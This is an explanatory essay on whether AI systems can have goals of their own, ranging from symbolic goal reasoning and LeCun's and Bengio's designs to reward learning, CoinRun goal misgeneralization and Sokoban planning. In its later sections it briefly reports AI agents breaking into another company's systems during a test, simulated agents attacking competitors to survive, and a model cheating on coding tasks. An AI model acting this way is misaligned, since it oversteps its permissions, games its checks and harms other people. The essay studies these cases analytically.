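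The system still needs a source for its new goal. *Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments* (2024) describes goal reasoning as selecting from a predefined set. In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024), a human trainer can overrule the system's choice of goal. The system then adds an exception to its rules so that it makes the trainer's choice in similar situations. The robot would alert maintenance because a rule or a trainer had connected leaks with alerts.

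An agent that disobeys its user may still be following someone else's instructions. *R-HTN* (2026) compares "compliant" agents, which consider only the user's task, with agents that also check a set of built-in directives. If a directive forbids entering a red zone and the planned route crosses it, one type of agent looks ahead and finds another way to reach the user's goal. The directive that overrides part of the user's plan was built into the agent, so the change of route doesn't show independence.

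### Goals that outlast their purpose

In Soar, a subgoal disappears once it has served its purpose. Pei Wang designed NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) so that its subgoals don't automatically disappear in this way. *A General Theory of Intelligence* divides the goals of NARS into original ones, which people give it, and derivative ones, which it works out from its existing goals and beliefs. For example, a robot with the original goal of delivering parcels might believe that clear corridors make deliveries faster, and derive the goal of keeping corridors clear.

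Before deciding whether to act on a derived goal, NARS uses it to adjust an outcome's "desire-value", which measures how desirable the outcome is according to all the goals NARS has considered. For example, clearing corridors might be good for deliveries but bad for saving power. NARS pursues only outcomes with a high enough desire-value, and if two of them conflict, it pursues the one with the higher value.

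From then on, the derived goal doesn't depend on the one that produced it. If the hospital starts sending parcels through pneumatic tubes, the robot may keep moving beds out of corridors even though it has nothing to deliver. If deliveries resume, the two goals will compete for its time. Wang calls this "goal alienation" and thinks it happens in people too, for example when they play games that once had a practical purpose just for fun. He argues that it is inevitable in any truly intelligent system, because a system with limited resources cannot keep checking every goal against its origins. A derived goal may also turn out to be useful for something else.

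"Inevitable" seems too strong, since a system could at least keep track of where its most important goals came from. But NARS shows how a program could end up pursuing a goal that nobody gave it and that no longer serves any goal it was given. It is less clear that this would make the goal the robot's own. NARS favours goals that fit well with its others, which is a little like reconsidering them. But the robot keeps clearing corridors mainly because it has lost track of the reason, and a person's goal of saving money does not become more his own because he has forgotten why he saves.

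### LeCun's fixed cost module

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, combined a learned world model with basic aims that learning cannot change. The world model predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module gives each predicted state s a score, which the agent tries to keep low:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The IC terms are the intrinsic cost, which designers hard-wire to measure things like damage, low battery or the pain of nearby humans. The TC terms are the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost so the agent does not have to simulate every distant consequence. A separate module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v to suit the task.

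Suppose the delivery robot has only two intrinsic costs, one for battery use and one for lateness. The east route has a battery cost of 3 and a lateness cost of 1. The west route passes a charger, so its battery cost is 1, but its lateness cost is 2. With equal weights, the totals are 4 for east and 3 for west, so the robot goes west. If the configurator triples the weight on lateness for an urgent parcel, the totals become 6 for east and 7 for west, so the robot goes east. The configurator has changed the robot's priorities without changing either cost function.

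LeCun required the intrinsic cost to be immutable, to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. The agent therefore could not revise its basic aims, however much it learned about hospitals. In this respect it would resemble a fox, except that engineers would have chosen its aims.

The proposal leaves two questions open. The first is how to build and train the configurator, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists as unfinished work. If the configurator could set a weight close to zero, it could in effect switch off one of the "immutable" costs. The second is what to put in the intrinsic cost. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that the design might lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem about that module.

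### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, wants to keep the world model and leave out the goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a system receives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and outputs 0.05.

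They define a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, whereas a program that has learned only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference. They add that a goal requires a persistent state to keep track of it. The inference machine would have no such state, because it would answer each question separately.

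A predictor could still pick up goals by accident. It could learn them by imitating people, since people often pursue goals in what they write. The designers therefore want the training data to record that someone made a claim separately from whether the claim is true. A predictor could also acquire goals by influencing what it predicts, much as a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose can make the prediction come true by playing badly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that the consequences of releasing a prediction never affect training. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden aims.

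The proof does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor. The design is also incomplete, because Bengio and his co-authors state what the data preparation must achieve but give no algorithm for it. How well the proof's assumptions hold for a real network is an empirical question.

Using the predictor to act reintroduces a goal. A hospital could write a short program that uses the predictor to estimate how likely the parcel is to arrive by noon on each route, rejects any route with too high a risk of harm, and sends the robot along the best of the others. The goal would be a line in that program, where anyone could read it. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could make an agent by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, then doing it. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the idea is more compatible with agency than his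 early presentations suggested. If the design works, it will be strong evidence that engineers can separate knowledge from goals, and any goal in the finished system will be easy to trace to the person who wrote it into the program.

### The argument for explicit goals

LeCun proposed his design mainly as a way to build more capable AI, and Bengio proposed his mainly for safety. Explicit storage also suggests an argument that symbolic designs are the better route to machines with their own goals:

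1. A goal can be a system's own only if the system represents it and can reason about it.
2. Explicit storage secures both of these.
3. Designs that store goals explicitly are therefore better placed to have goals of their own.

The first premise is plausible if a system owns a goal only when it endorses the goal or can revise it, since it can do neither without considering the goal. The premise is much less plausible if ownership depends on who has authority over the system, or if a fox's goals are its own.

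The second premise is only partly right. A program that stores a goal explicitly and uses it to choose its actions does represent that goal, but it may not be able to reason about it. Rao and Georgeff write that their agent has "no direct control over its beliefs and desires" and can choose only what to do with its intentions. The delivery robot can work out whether the east corridor is a good way to Ward 3, but no step in its cycle evaluates whether the parcel is worth delivering. A designer could add such a step, but the program would then need a standard for judging its desires, and that standard would probably be another stored goal.

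Storing goals explicitly may help the people in charge control a system more than it helps the system become independent. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a system could record each goal's source, priority, authorisation and criteria for completion. The entry for the parcel might name the nurse, the time of the request and the signature that counts as delivery. The system could use these records to detect unauthorised changes, which would make it harder for the robot to turn the delivery into a goal of its own. The paper adds that such records "cannot decide which values a system should adopt".

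The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that learned systems cannot store their goals explicitly. Jackson proposed combining neural networks with an internal language based on English, because he thought formal logic was too rigid for the full range of human goals. An English sentence can easily express that one person wants another to want something. A language model that writes its aims in a file and reads them back already does something similar, though the file may not actually guide it. The argument therefore supports giving a system a record of its goals and a way to question them, but engineers could do this with either symbolic or learned world models.

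### If someone typed in the first goal

The main objection to all these designs is that their first goals came from people. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) points out that standard theories let an agent adopt a new goal only as a means to a goal it already has. If so, every later goal derives from one that a designer or user typed in.

A defender can reasonably reply that people do not choose their first goals either, and that a goal may become someone's own when they later examine it and keep it, as seems to happen with adults who keep a childhood faith after examining it. But the designs above include very little examination of this kind. The BDI agent deletes goals because they are finished or impossible, and goal-reasoning systems mostly switch between goals that people prepared.

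A better candidate would be a robot that was given several goals and dropped one because it conflicted with the others, even though the robot could still achieve it. A critic could say that the robot judged that goal by its remaining goals, which somebody had also programmed in. But people also give up one inherited value because of others they inherited, so this criticism would apply to them as well.

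The 2015 paper suggests starting with agents that follow rules and have no goals. The agent observes its own behaviour and infers what goal it seems to be pursuing. It becomes goal-directed only if it then adopts that goal and uses it to guide its later behaviour. For example, a robot might have a rule to return to its charger whenever its battery falls to 20%. It could conclude that it acts as if it wanted to stay charged, adopt that as a goal, and begin to avoid long detours, which the rule does not mention. The robot would have inferred the goal itself, from behaviour produced by a rule that someone had programmed.

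### When the world model outgrows the goal

A goal written by hand can lose its meaning if the system later replaces the concepts in it, as in Totschnig's example of phlogiston. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that does not mention atoms, it has no obvious way to tell which states satisfy its goal.

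His worked example is much simpler. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The goal gives the four squares the values 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent then discovers the corridor has five squares, so it needs five values.

De Blanc solves this by translating each new square into an old one. His program searches for the translation that makes the two models match as closely as possible on where each move leads and what the agent sees. The agent can see the left end, the right end or neither. The table shows the best translation the program found and the resulting values. The last row uses the same translation for a different goal, standing on the old square 3.

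| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal is the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal is old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. The other goal, old square 3, is harder to translate because it was both the third square from the left and the one next to the right-hand end, and these are different squares in the longer corridor. The translation maps it to the square next to the end. That is the wrong square if the programmer meant the third from the left, and neither model contains information about which one the programmer meant.

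De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because the set of possible inputs stays the same. But the agent might then manipulate the signal instead of changing the world as the designers wanted.

LeCun's design may have this problem too. In the discussion below the critique of LeCun's proposal, the critic asks how an immutable cost module can work if its inputs are learned variables that keep changing. If a robot's cost depends on a variable that tracks the distance to the nearest person, further training could make that variable track something else. The robot's aim would then have changed without anyone editing the module. A symbolic program can also lose the meaning of its goal, but the problem may be easier to notice if the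 goal contains a word that the new model lacks.

De Blanc suggested that programmers could set up all the translations before switching the agent on. The agent would then only be applying their method. But if it had to decide for itself whether "square 3" meant the third square from the left or the square next to the end, its new goal would partly be its own choice, since it would be settling a question its programmers didn't know they had left open.

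## Goals that arise through training

Developers who train a network specify its goal even less fully than the programmers who gave de Blanc's agent the goal of reaching "square 3". They choose a reward but do not write a goal into the network, and several different goals may earn the same reward during training.

### What reward does to a network

It is natural to assume that a trained agent wants reward, since the whole procedure is set up to make reward go up. But in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, reward only scales the changes to the weights. After the agent takes action a in situation s, the procedure changes each weight w by

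Δw = ε R ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂w

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action, R is the reward that followed, and ε is again the step size.

Suppose one weight, w, in a network controls whether a character in a game runs left or right, and the two are equally likely at first. The character runs right and earns a reward of 10. If the learning rate ε is 0.1 and the probability of running right is 1 / (1 + e^−w), the weight rises from 0 to 0.5 and the probability rises from 50% to 62%. The training procedure used the reward to calculate this change, but the network never received the reward as an input. It may therefore have become more likely to run right in that situation without learning anything about reward.

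*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a person who presses a button to reward an AI each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the calculations that led to it, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. The AI may later learn what the button does, but its thoughts about the button have never led to reward, so it has no particular reason to seize the button. If the AI cares about clearing up trash, it may even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the AI to care about something else.

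One objection is that training selects agents that collect a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always comes with reward. If reward comes only from reaching the one red object around, an agent that seeks red things will do as well as one that seeks reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people care more about other things.

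Whether learning algorithms aim at reward is not settled. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that a broad range of them do. Some algorithms provably find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner answered that the proofs assume a kind of exhaustive exploration that would quickly destroy a real robot.

Turner's argument applies most directly to model-free methods such as PPO. Agents in the Dreamer series train on predicted rewards, which brings them closer to pursuing reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen existing thoughts about reward.

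*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how different motivations could lead to equally good performance in training. A coding model might want reward itself. It might want some distant outcome, such as a world full of paper clips, and score well so that its developers will deploy it. Or it might have several narrower drives, such as wanting tests to pass, that together earn a top score. The essay adds that current models do not behave in the way that would earn the most reward, and that much of their behaviour still reflects the text they were first trained on.

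### The coin at the end of the level

One way to find out which goal a network has learned is to separate things that always went together in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, so it exactly matched the goal the researchers intended.

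A computer generated a wide variety of levels, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent was still good at avoiding enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it ran straight on when it passed the coin. Someone who saw only the 59% figure might have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin in just over half of the levels.

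To test whether the agent was running right or heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The agent's training had also produced a second network, called the critic, which estimates how much reward remains and helps to train the policy. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall. Training with one reward had therefore produced two networks that favoured different things, neither of which was the coin.

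In another game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were now useless. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it had collected.

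More varied training can prevent mistakes like these. The CoinRun agent improved greatly when 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to find them anywhere.

These experiments show that a network can be skilful and still pursue something its designers did not intend. They are weaker evidence that the network has a goal in the strict sense, meaning an internal representation of an outcome that guides its actions. Langosco and colleagues inferred the goal from behaviour, by asking whether a goal explains the agent's movements better than a fixed rule does. An agent could run right and jump over obstacles without representing the end of the level.

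### Plans inside a Sokoban network

A network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban provides evidence of something closer to a goal in the strict sense. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned entirely from reward, over 250 million moves, and had neither a separate world model nor a built-in planner. Networks of this type had outperformed MuZero at Sokoban, although MuZero has both.

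The network's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. Before every move, the network repeats its calculation three times. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the numbers for a square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so they were probably reading information the network had computed.

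When the researchers drew these predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network started with an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five moves, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

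The researchers then edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one it would never take and the long route as the one it would take. They counted an edit as successful only if the network followed the long route and still solved the level. Edits to the player's route succeeded 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's route succeeded 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

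This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. Nobody programmed the planning procedure, and it does not look like the planners researchers usually add to such systems. The result covers mainly one type of network in one game, and Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

In every successful edit in the study, the Sokoban network took a worse route but still got all the boxes onto their targets. Its goal therefore seems to be at least partly independent of any particular plan, but the edits do not show where in the network the goal is stored, or whether it is stored at all. The designers intended and rewarded this goal, and the network worked out for itself how to pursue it, whereas the CoinRun agent ended up with an unintended goal and may not plan at all.

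### Agents that set their own tasks

Some researchers deliberately build agents that choose what to do. One method is to reward the agent for curiosity, for example for its own prediction errors:

R = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

Here ŝ′ is the state the agent expected and s′ is the state it observed. A robot with this reward will seek out things it predicts poorly. It may also never stop watching someone roll dice, because the next roll is always hard to predict. Designers can avoid this by rewarding a fall in the prediction error rather than the error itself. If the error for the dice stays at 5, watching them brings no reward, but if the error for a stiff drawer falls from 5 to 2 as the robot practises with it, the robot gets a reward of 3.

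Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents with only this kind of curiosity do not represent goals. The reward makes them explore, but there is nothing in particular they are trying to achieve. They contrast these agents with "autotelic" ones, from the Greek for "self" and "end", which generate their own goals and learn to reach them. They define a goal as a pair:

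g = (z, R_g)

The first part, z, is a compact description of the goal, such as the target coordinates for a block. The second, R_g, is a function that measures progress, such as how close the block is to that spot. An autotelic robot might choose a spot, try to push the block there, score its own attempt, learn from the score and choose another spot. An ordinary goal-conditioned robot could learn the same skill, but an engineer would supply the spots and the scores.

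The autotelic robot's goals may not be its own, even though no engineer decided that the block should go to that particular spot and none may ever know that the robot tried to put it there. Colas and colleagues note that designers can often turn an ordinary goal-conditioned agent into an autotelic one by moving the goal generator inside it. The same rule might then produce the same goals in the same order. If the goals belonged to the engineers before the move, it is hard to see why they would belong to the robot afterwards.

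*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) similarly argues that when a language model proposes its own tasks, its goals are "always constrained by its implementation or system prompt", even if the prompt is as vague as an instruction to maximise long-term creative impact.

But people did not choose their curiosity either. A child who spends an afternoon damming a stream is acting on a drive that evolution produced, and we would still say that building the dam was the child's own idea. So particular goals can be one's own even when the general drive behind them comes from outside. Unlike the robot, though, the child can stop and wonder whether the dam is worth finishing. The robot replaces one spot with another because it follows a rule that it cannot question. Its goals are its own only in the limited sense that nobody else picked them.

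### What language models bring to a task

A language model can write objections to a rule, which makes it harder to say where its goals come from. The most obvious source is the prompt. A user who asks for a train timetable gives the model a goal, much as Winograd's users gave SHRDLU one. Training also gives the model dispositions, which are easiest to see when the prompt contains few instructions or when the model does something nobody asked for.

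In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents, each running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, alone on identical simulated islands for 30 hours without giving them a task. Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The software told each agent to begin and prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. The agents built towers, tried to beat their own height records, bowled the rock at cubes and tested how far they could throw things. One agent lost its ring in the sea and built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. Another spent most of its time arranging cubes into pictures and never went onto any of the high platforms.

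An important part of the agents' guidance was a file that described them as curious, easily bored and keen to explore. This explains why they did not sit still, but not why one of them bowled and another drew butterflies. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents with a shorter prompt and no file. That comparison can separate the effects of the file from those of training, but no change to the prompt can remove what the model learned from human-written text about games, monuments and boredom.

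Some dispositions compete with the assigned task. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which language-model agents that were short of resources sometimes put their own survival before their task, and even attacked competitors. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to be driven mainly by wanting to know how the test would score them, which nobody had asked them to find out. This motive may have been a lasting interest that training had strengthened, or only a step towards passing the test.

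Dispositions can also depend on the setting. *The behavioral selection model* mentions a model studied by Anthropic's researchers that cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in conversation. Such a model may not have a single set of goals across settings.

Some researchers explain such differences by saying that language models play characters. A model learns from text by people with many different aims, so it can continue text by a saint or a swindler. Further training makes one character, usually a helpful assistant, the default. On this view, the goals in a model's output belong to the character and not to the network, just as Macbeth's ambition does not belong to the actor. The island agents fit this description fairly well. The file gave them a character called Eko, and they acted as one might expect a curious character to act.

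But an actor has other goals outside the play, whereas a network may have no goals apart from those of its characters. Unlike Macbeth, a character that controls software can delete a real file, regardless of whose goal that served. The comparison is more useful as a reminder that "the system" could mean the weights, the character, or the whole agent, including its prompt and notes. The island agents kept their knowledge in text files, and when Cloos and colleagues deleted the notes about a technique, the agents got worse at the task that needed it. If an agent's goals are also partly in its notes, the same weights could support many agents with different goals.

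### The argument for learned goals

In *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?* (2021), the psychologist James McClelland, who had developed neural networks with Rumelhart, wrote that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo "has no will of its own". He contrasted it with scientists, who set themselves long-term goals. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib wrote that AI systems already pursue goals of their own, meaning goals that differ from those of their makers and users. They argued that these goals come from a mixture of training, prompts and stored memories that no person fully controls.

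For their purpose, which is to work out how the law could give AI agents incentives, this meaning of "own" may be enough. An agent that wants something its owner does not want can cause trouble whether or not the goal is its own in any deeper sense. But the same facts suggest a more ambitious argument in favour of learned systems:

1. A goal can be a system's own only if no designer wrote it in.
2. Training gives networks goals that no designer wrote in.
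3. Learned systems are therefore better placed than hand-written ones to have goals of their own.

The first premise is a milder version of the view that a goal is one's own only if nobody else put it there. It excludes goals that a designer chose but allows those with other outside causes, such as genes or luck, so it does not immediately rule out people having their own goals. But it is still wrong in some ordinary cases. If parents set out to raise an honest child and succeed, we would not normally say that the grown child's honesty belongs to the parents. Those who think ownership depends on endorsement, on the ability to revise a goal or on who has authority over the system have no reason to accept the premise.

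The second premise is true of the CoinRun agent, since nobody programmed it to run right. It is less clearly true of a language model whose developers wrote a long description of the character they wanted and trained the model to fit it. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that a model may be more likely to acquire the motivations its developers intend if they make those motivations very salient to it. When that works, the developers have chosen the model's goal, even though they instilled it through examples and rewards rather than code.

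The premise is therefore most convincing when training goes wrong. A CoinRun agent trained with coins in many places goes for the coin, as its designers wanted, so by this argument its goal is borrowed. An agent that runs past the coin, because it was trained with the coin in the same place too often, may have a goal of its own. Yet it doesn't seem any more independent than the first agent, since the two differ only in where their designers put the coin during training.

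The main objection to the whole argument is that goals acquired by accident are no more one's own than goals given by instruction. In the earlier example, scientists replaced a selfish father's values overnight. If a lightning strike had made the same changes to his brain, nobody would have designed his new values, but they would seem just as foreign to him.

Supporters of the argument can answer that human goals are accidents too, produced by evolution, a comparison that Langosco and colleagues make. This is a fair reply to the claim that an accidental goal can never be one's own, but it does not show that being accidental helps make a goal one's own. If people make such goals their own, they presumably do it by living with them, weighing them against each other and sometimes giving one up.

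The conclusion also confuses learned goals with learned knowledge, which are separate in LeCun's design and in Ziebart's taxi program. The parcel robot that keeps clearing corridors after deliveries have stopped has a goal that nobody programmed, and it could achieve that goal by symbolic reasoning alone. Even if unprogrammed goals were the right thing to look for, they would not be a special advantage of systems with learned world models.

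Learned systems may have a better claim to having their own goals for a different reason. Some of them can now reason about goals in general terms. Nothing suggests that the CoinRun agent can compare running right with any other goal, and the Sokoban network appears to evaluate routes but not whether moving boxes is worthwhile. A language model can give a sensible answer when asked whether its goal is a good one. But its standards for judging the goal came from the same training as the goal, so it is in much the same position as the father.

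Researchers know little about what happens when a model reflects on its own motivations for a long time. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that the selection model leaves out the effects of reflection and deliberation on an AI's motivations, and calls this an important omission. One of the island agents discovered that it had wrongly recorded that the rock could not be placed, and changed its plans. A more relevant case would be an agent that reconsidered the description of itself as curious, decided for reasons it could explain that exploring was not worth its time, and kept acting on that decision after its context was reset.

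## The argument that only self-maintaining systems have their own goals

Even if one of the island agents gave up exploring for good reasons, some philosophers and biologists would deny that it had goals of its own. They think that nothing can matter to a system that does not have to keep itself in existence, whether its knowledge is symbolic or learned. Their argument has four steps:

1. A goal is a system's own only if success or failure matters to that system.
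2. Success or failure can matter only to something whose continued existence depends on its own activity.
3. Present computers do not keep themselves in existence.
4. Present computers therefore have no goals of their own.

### Jonas and the torpedo

The second premise comes largely from the 20th-century philosopher Hans Jonas. Early researchers in cybernetics had explained purposeful behaviour as feedback. A target-seeking torpedo, for example, senses where its target is and corrects its course. Jonas asked whether anything in the torpedo could own this purpose. He concluded that a purposeful agent must have, besides sensing and moving, some concern that connects the two.

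Jonas thought this concern came from metabolism. A feedback machine such as a torpedo can sit switched off in a warehouse for years and still exist, but an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". He called the organism's situation "needful freedom". A living thing constantly replaces its matter, so it does not depend on any particular atoms, but it always needs new ones.

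### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) used Jonas's idea to criticise robotics. They belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which holds that minds grow out of the way living things maintain themselves. Bacteria are the simplest example. According to Thompson (2011), they swim towards higher concentrations of sucrose because sucrose is food for them, and more food is better than less. The table uses this example to explain the school's main terms.

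| Term | Meaning | In the bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| Autopoiesis | A network of processes continually makes its own components and holds itself together as a unit | Metabolism builds the membrane, which stops the chemicals of metabolism from drifting apart |
| Constitutive autonomy | The same circular dependence in general, whether or not the processes are chemical | The cell's chemistry is one case |
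| Precariousness | The system will fall apart unless it keeps working | The cell dies if metabolism stops |
| Adaptivity | The system detects whether its condition is getting better or worse, and responds | The cell changes direction when it is getting less sugar |
| Sense-making | The system responds to things according to what they mean for its survival | The cell treats sugar as food |

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity because autopoiesis is all or nothing. Suppose a cell dies when its energy reserve falls below 2 units, and the reserve is now 5 and falling by 1 unit a minute. The cell has three minutes left, but by the standard of autopoiesis it is no worse off than a cell with 50 units, since both are still maintaining themselves. Only a cell that can detect the fall and act to counter it can treat some situations as better than others. Barandiaran and Moreno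 add that this requires a regulatory subsystem partly independent of the rest of the metabolism.

Froese and Ziemke think an agent needs both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity to have its own goals, but they do not claim that these are sufficient. They concede that strict logic does not establish the link between precarious existence and a meaningful point of view, and they ask readers to judge the link by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

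### The robot with hunger and thirst

Froese and Ziemke call a goal intrinsic if the system generates it and extrinsic if someone imposes it from outside. Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality is similar, but it is about meaning rather than goals. A thermostat's goal is extrinsic. Froese and Ziemke say the same about a robot, described by the researcher Domenico Parisi, that has one input for hunger and another for thirst. These inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke think only an observer gives them the meaning of hunger and thirst. They see no essential difference between supplying what matters as an input signal and storing it as facts and rules.

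Another of their examples is a robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that it must stay on the left half. Crossing the middle would then count as a failure but make no difference to the robot. Falling off might damage the robot, but the rule against falling off also came from the experimenter.

Their own proposal, which is very demanding, is that engineers should create conditions in which an agent can form itself. They call this the hard problem of enactive AI. They argue that an engineer who builds an agent part by part imposes its identity from outside, and that using an evolutionary algorithm doesn't avoid this, because someone still has to specify roughly what is evolving.

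### Needs and affordances

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, reached a similar conclusion from biology. They argue that a system must want something to have a goal, and must have needs to want something. Organisms have needs because their parts continually produce and maintain one another, but algorithms don't maintain themselves this way, so "nothing matters to an algorithm". They apply this argument to planning programs, robots and deep learning, where a designer chooses the measure that training improves. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves.

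Roli and colleagues then made a stronger claim, that AGI is impossible for any algorithm. They argued that intelligence depends on spotting affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings present. An engine block can serve as a paperweight or crack open a coconut, and nobody can list all its possible uses in advance. They concluded that a robot with a coconut and an engine block could find out how to open the coconut only by luck or if its programming already implied the solution.

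This part of the argument looks much weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has worked out the rules of games it had never seen and made up a notation for each. Roli and colleagues could reply that Astra only recombined symbols it already had, but people also invent things by recombining what they know, so it is unclear what evidence would count against this reply. In any case, the claim about ability is separate from the claim about wanting, since a system might discover that an engine block can crack a coconut without caring whether the coconut opens.

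*How Organisms Come to Know the World* also claims that an AI agent's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so that none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation. A forum reply, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, objects that language models have plenty of such history in their trained weights and in the text they are working with. This is a fair objection to that claim, but it does not refute the main argument, because having a memory does not make a system self-maintaining.

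### Beds and oak trees

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, reaches a similar view without relying on precariousness. Aristotle held that natural things have an internal source of change and artefacts do not. An oak grows, feeds itself and reproduces by its nature. A wooden bed can burn or rot because it is wood, but its purpose as something to sleep on comes from the people who make and use it. Fourie classes AI systems as complex artefacts, whose ends come from design, training and deployment. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, likewise writes that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside.

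Fourie's account also explains why a machine might protect itself without having any stake in its own survival. Aristotle called something hypothetically necessary if it must be so for some end to be achieved. If someone wants a house, there must be bricks and beams. If a hospital wants a robot to deliver parcels all year, the robot must stay charged and in working order. The robot's self-preservation is then a means to an end that the hospital imposed.

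The CoinRun agent is harder to fit into this account. Its designers wanted it to reach the coin, but it learned to run right. Fourie allows for accidents, in which separate causes combine to produce something nobody aimed at, and this seems the best description of what happened. Since nobody imposed this aim on the agent, Fourie can deny that it is the agent's own goal only by claiming that artefacts have no internal source of ends, which a critic of the argument would dispute.

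### What "matters" means

The first premise seems reasonable, but "matters" could mean two things. One is that the system feels better or worse depending on what happens. In that case bacteria are a poor example, since few people are confident that a bacterium feels anything. Roli and colleagues say that the kind of choice they attribute to bacteria does not require consciousness or even cognition.

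"Matters" could instead mean that the system monitors some condition and acts to keep it within limits. The bacterium meets this definition, but so does a robot that keeps its battery charged. To exclude the robot, a defender has to appeal to the second premise and say that the condition must be the system's own continued existence. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which needs support beyond the example of the bacterium.

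### Caring about things other than survival

People care about many things that have nothing to do with staying alive. A mathematician may spend years on a proof with no practical use, and a hunger striker may risk death for a cause. Defenders can answer that the premise limits which systems can care about anything, but leaves open what those systems can care about. On this view, the hunger striker can care about the cause because she is a living thing that has to maintain herself, even though pursuing it may kill her.

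This answer is consistent, but it makes the premise harder to support. The bacterium example was persuasive because sugar helps keep the bacterium alive. If the hunger striker's goal can be her own while working against her survival, we need another explanation of why her survival is relevant to it. One possibility is that caring has to start with bodily needs and can later spread to other things. Even if caring develops this way, that would not show that something with a different history could never care.

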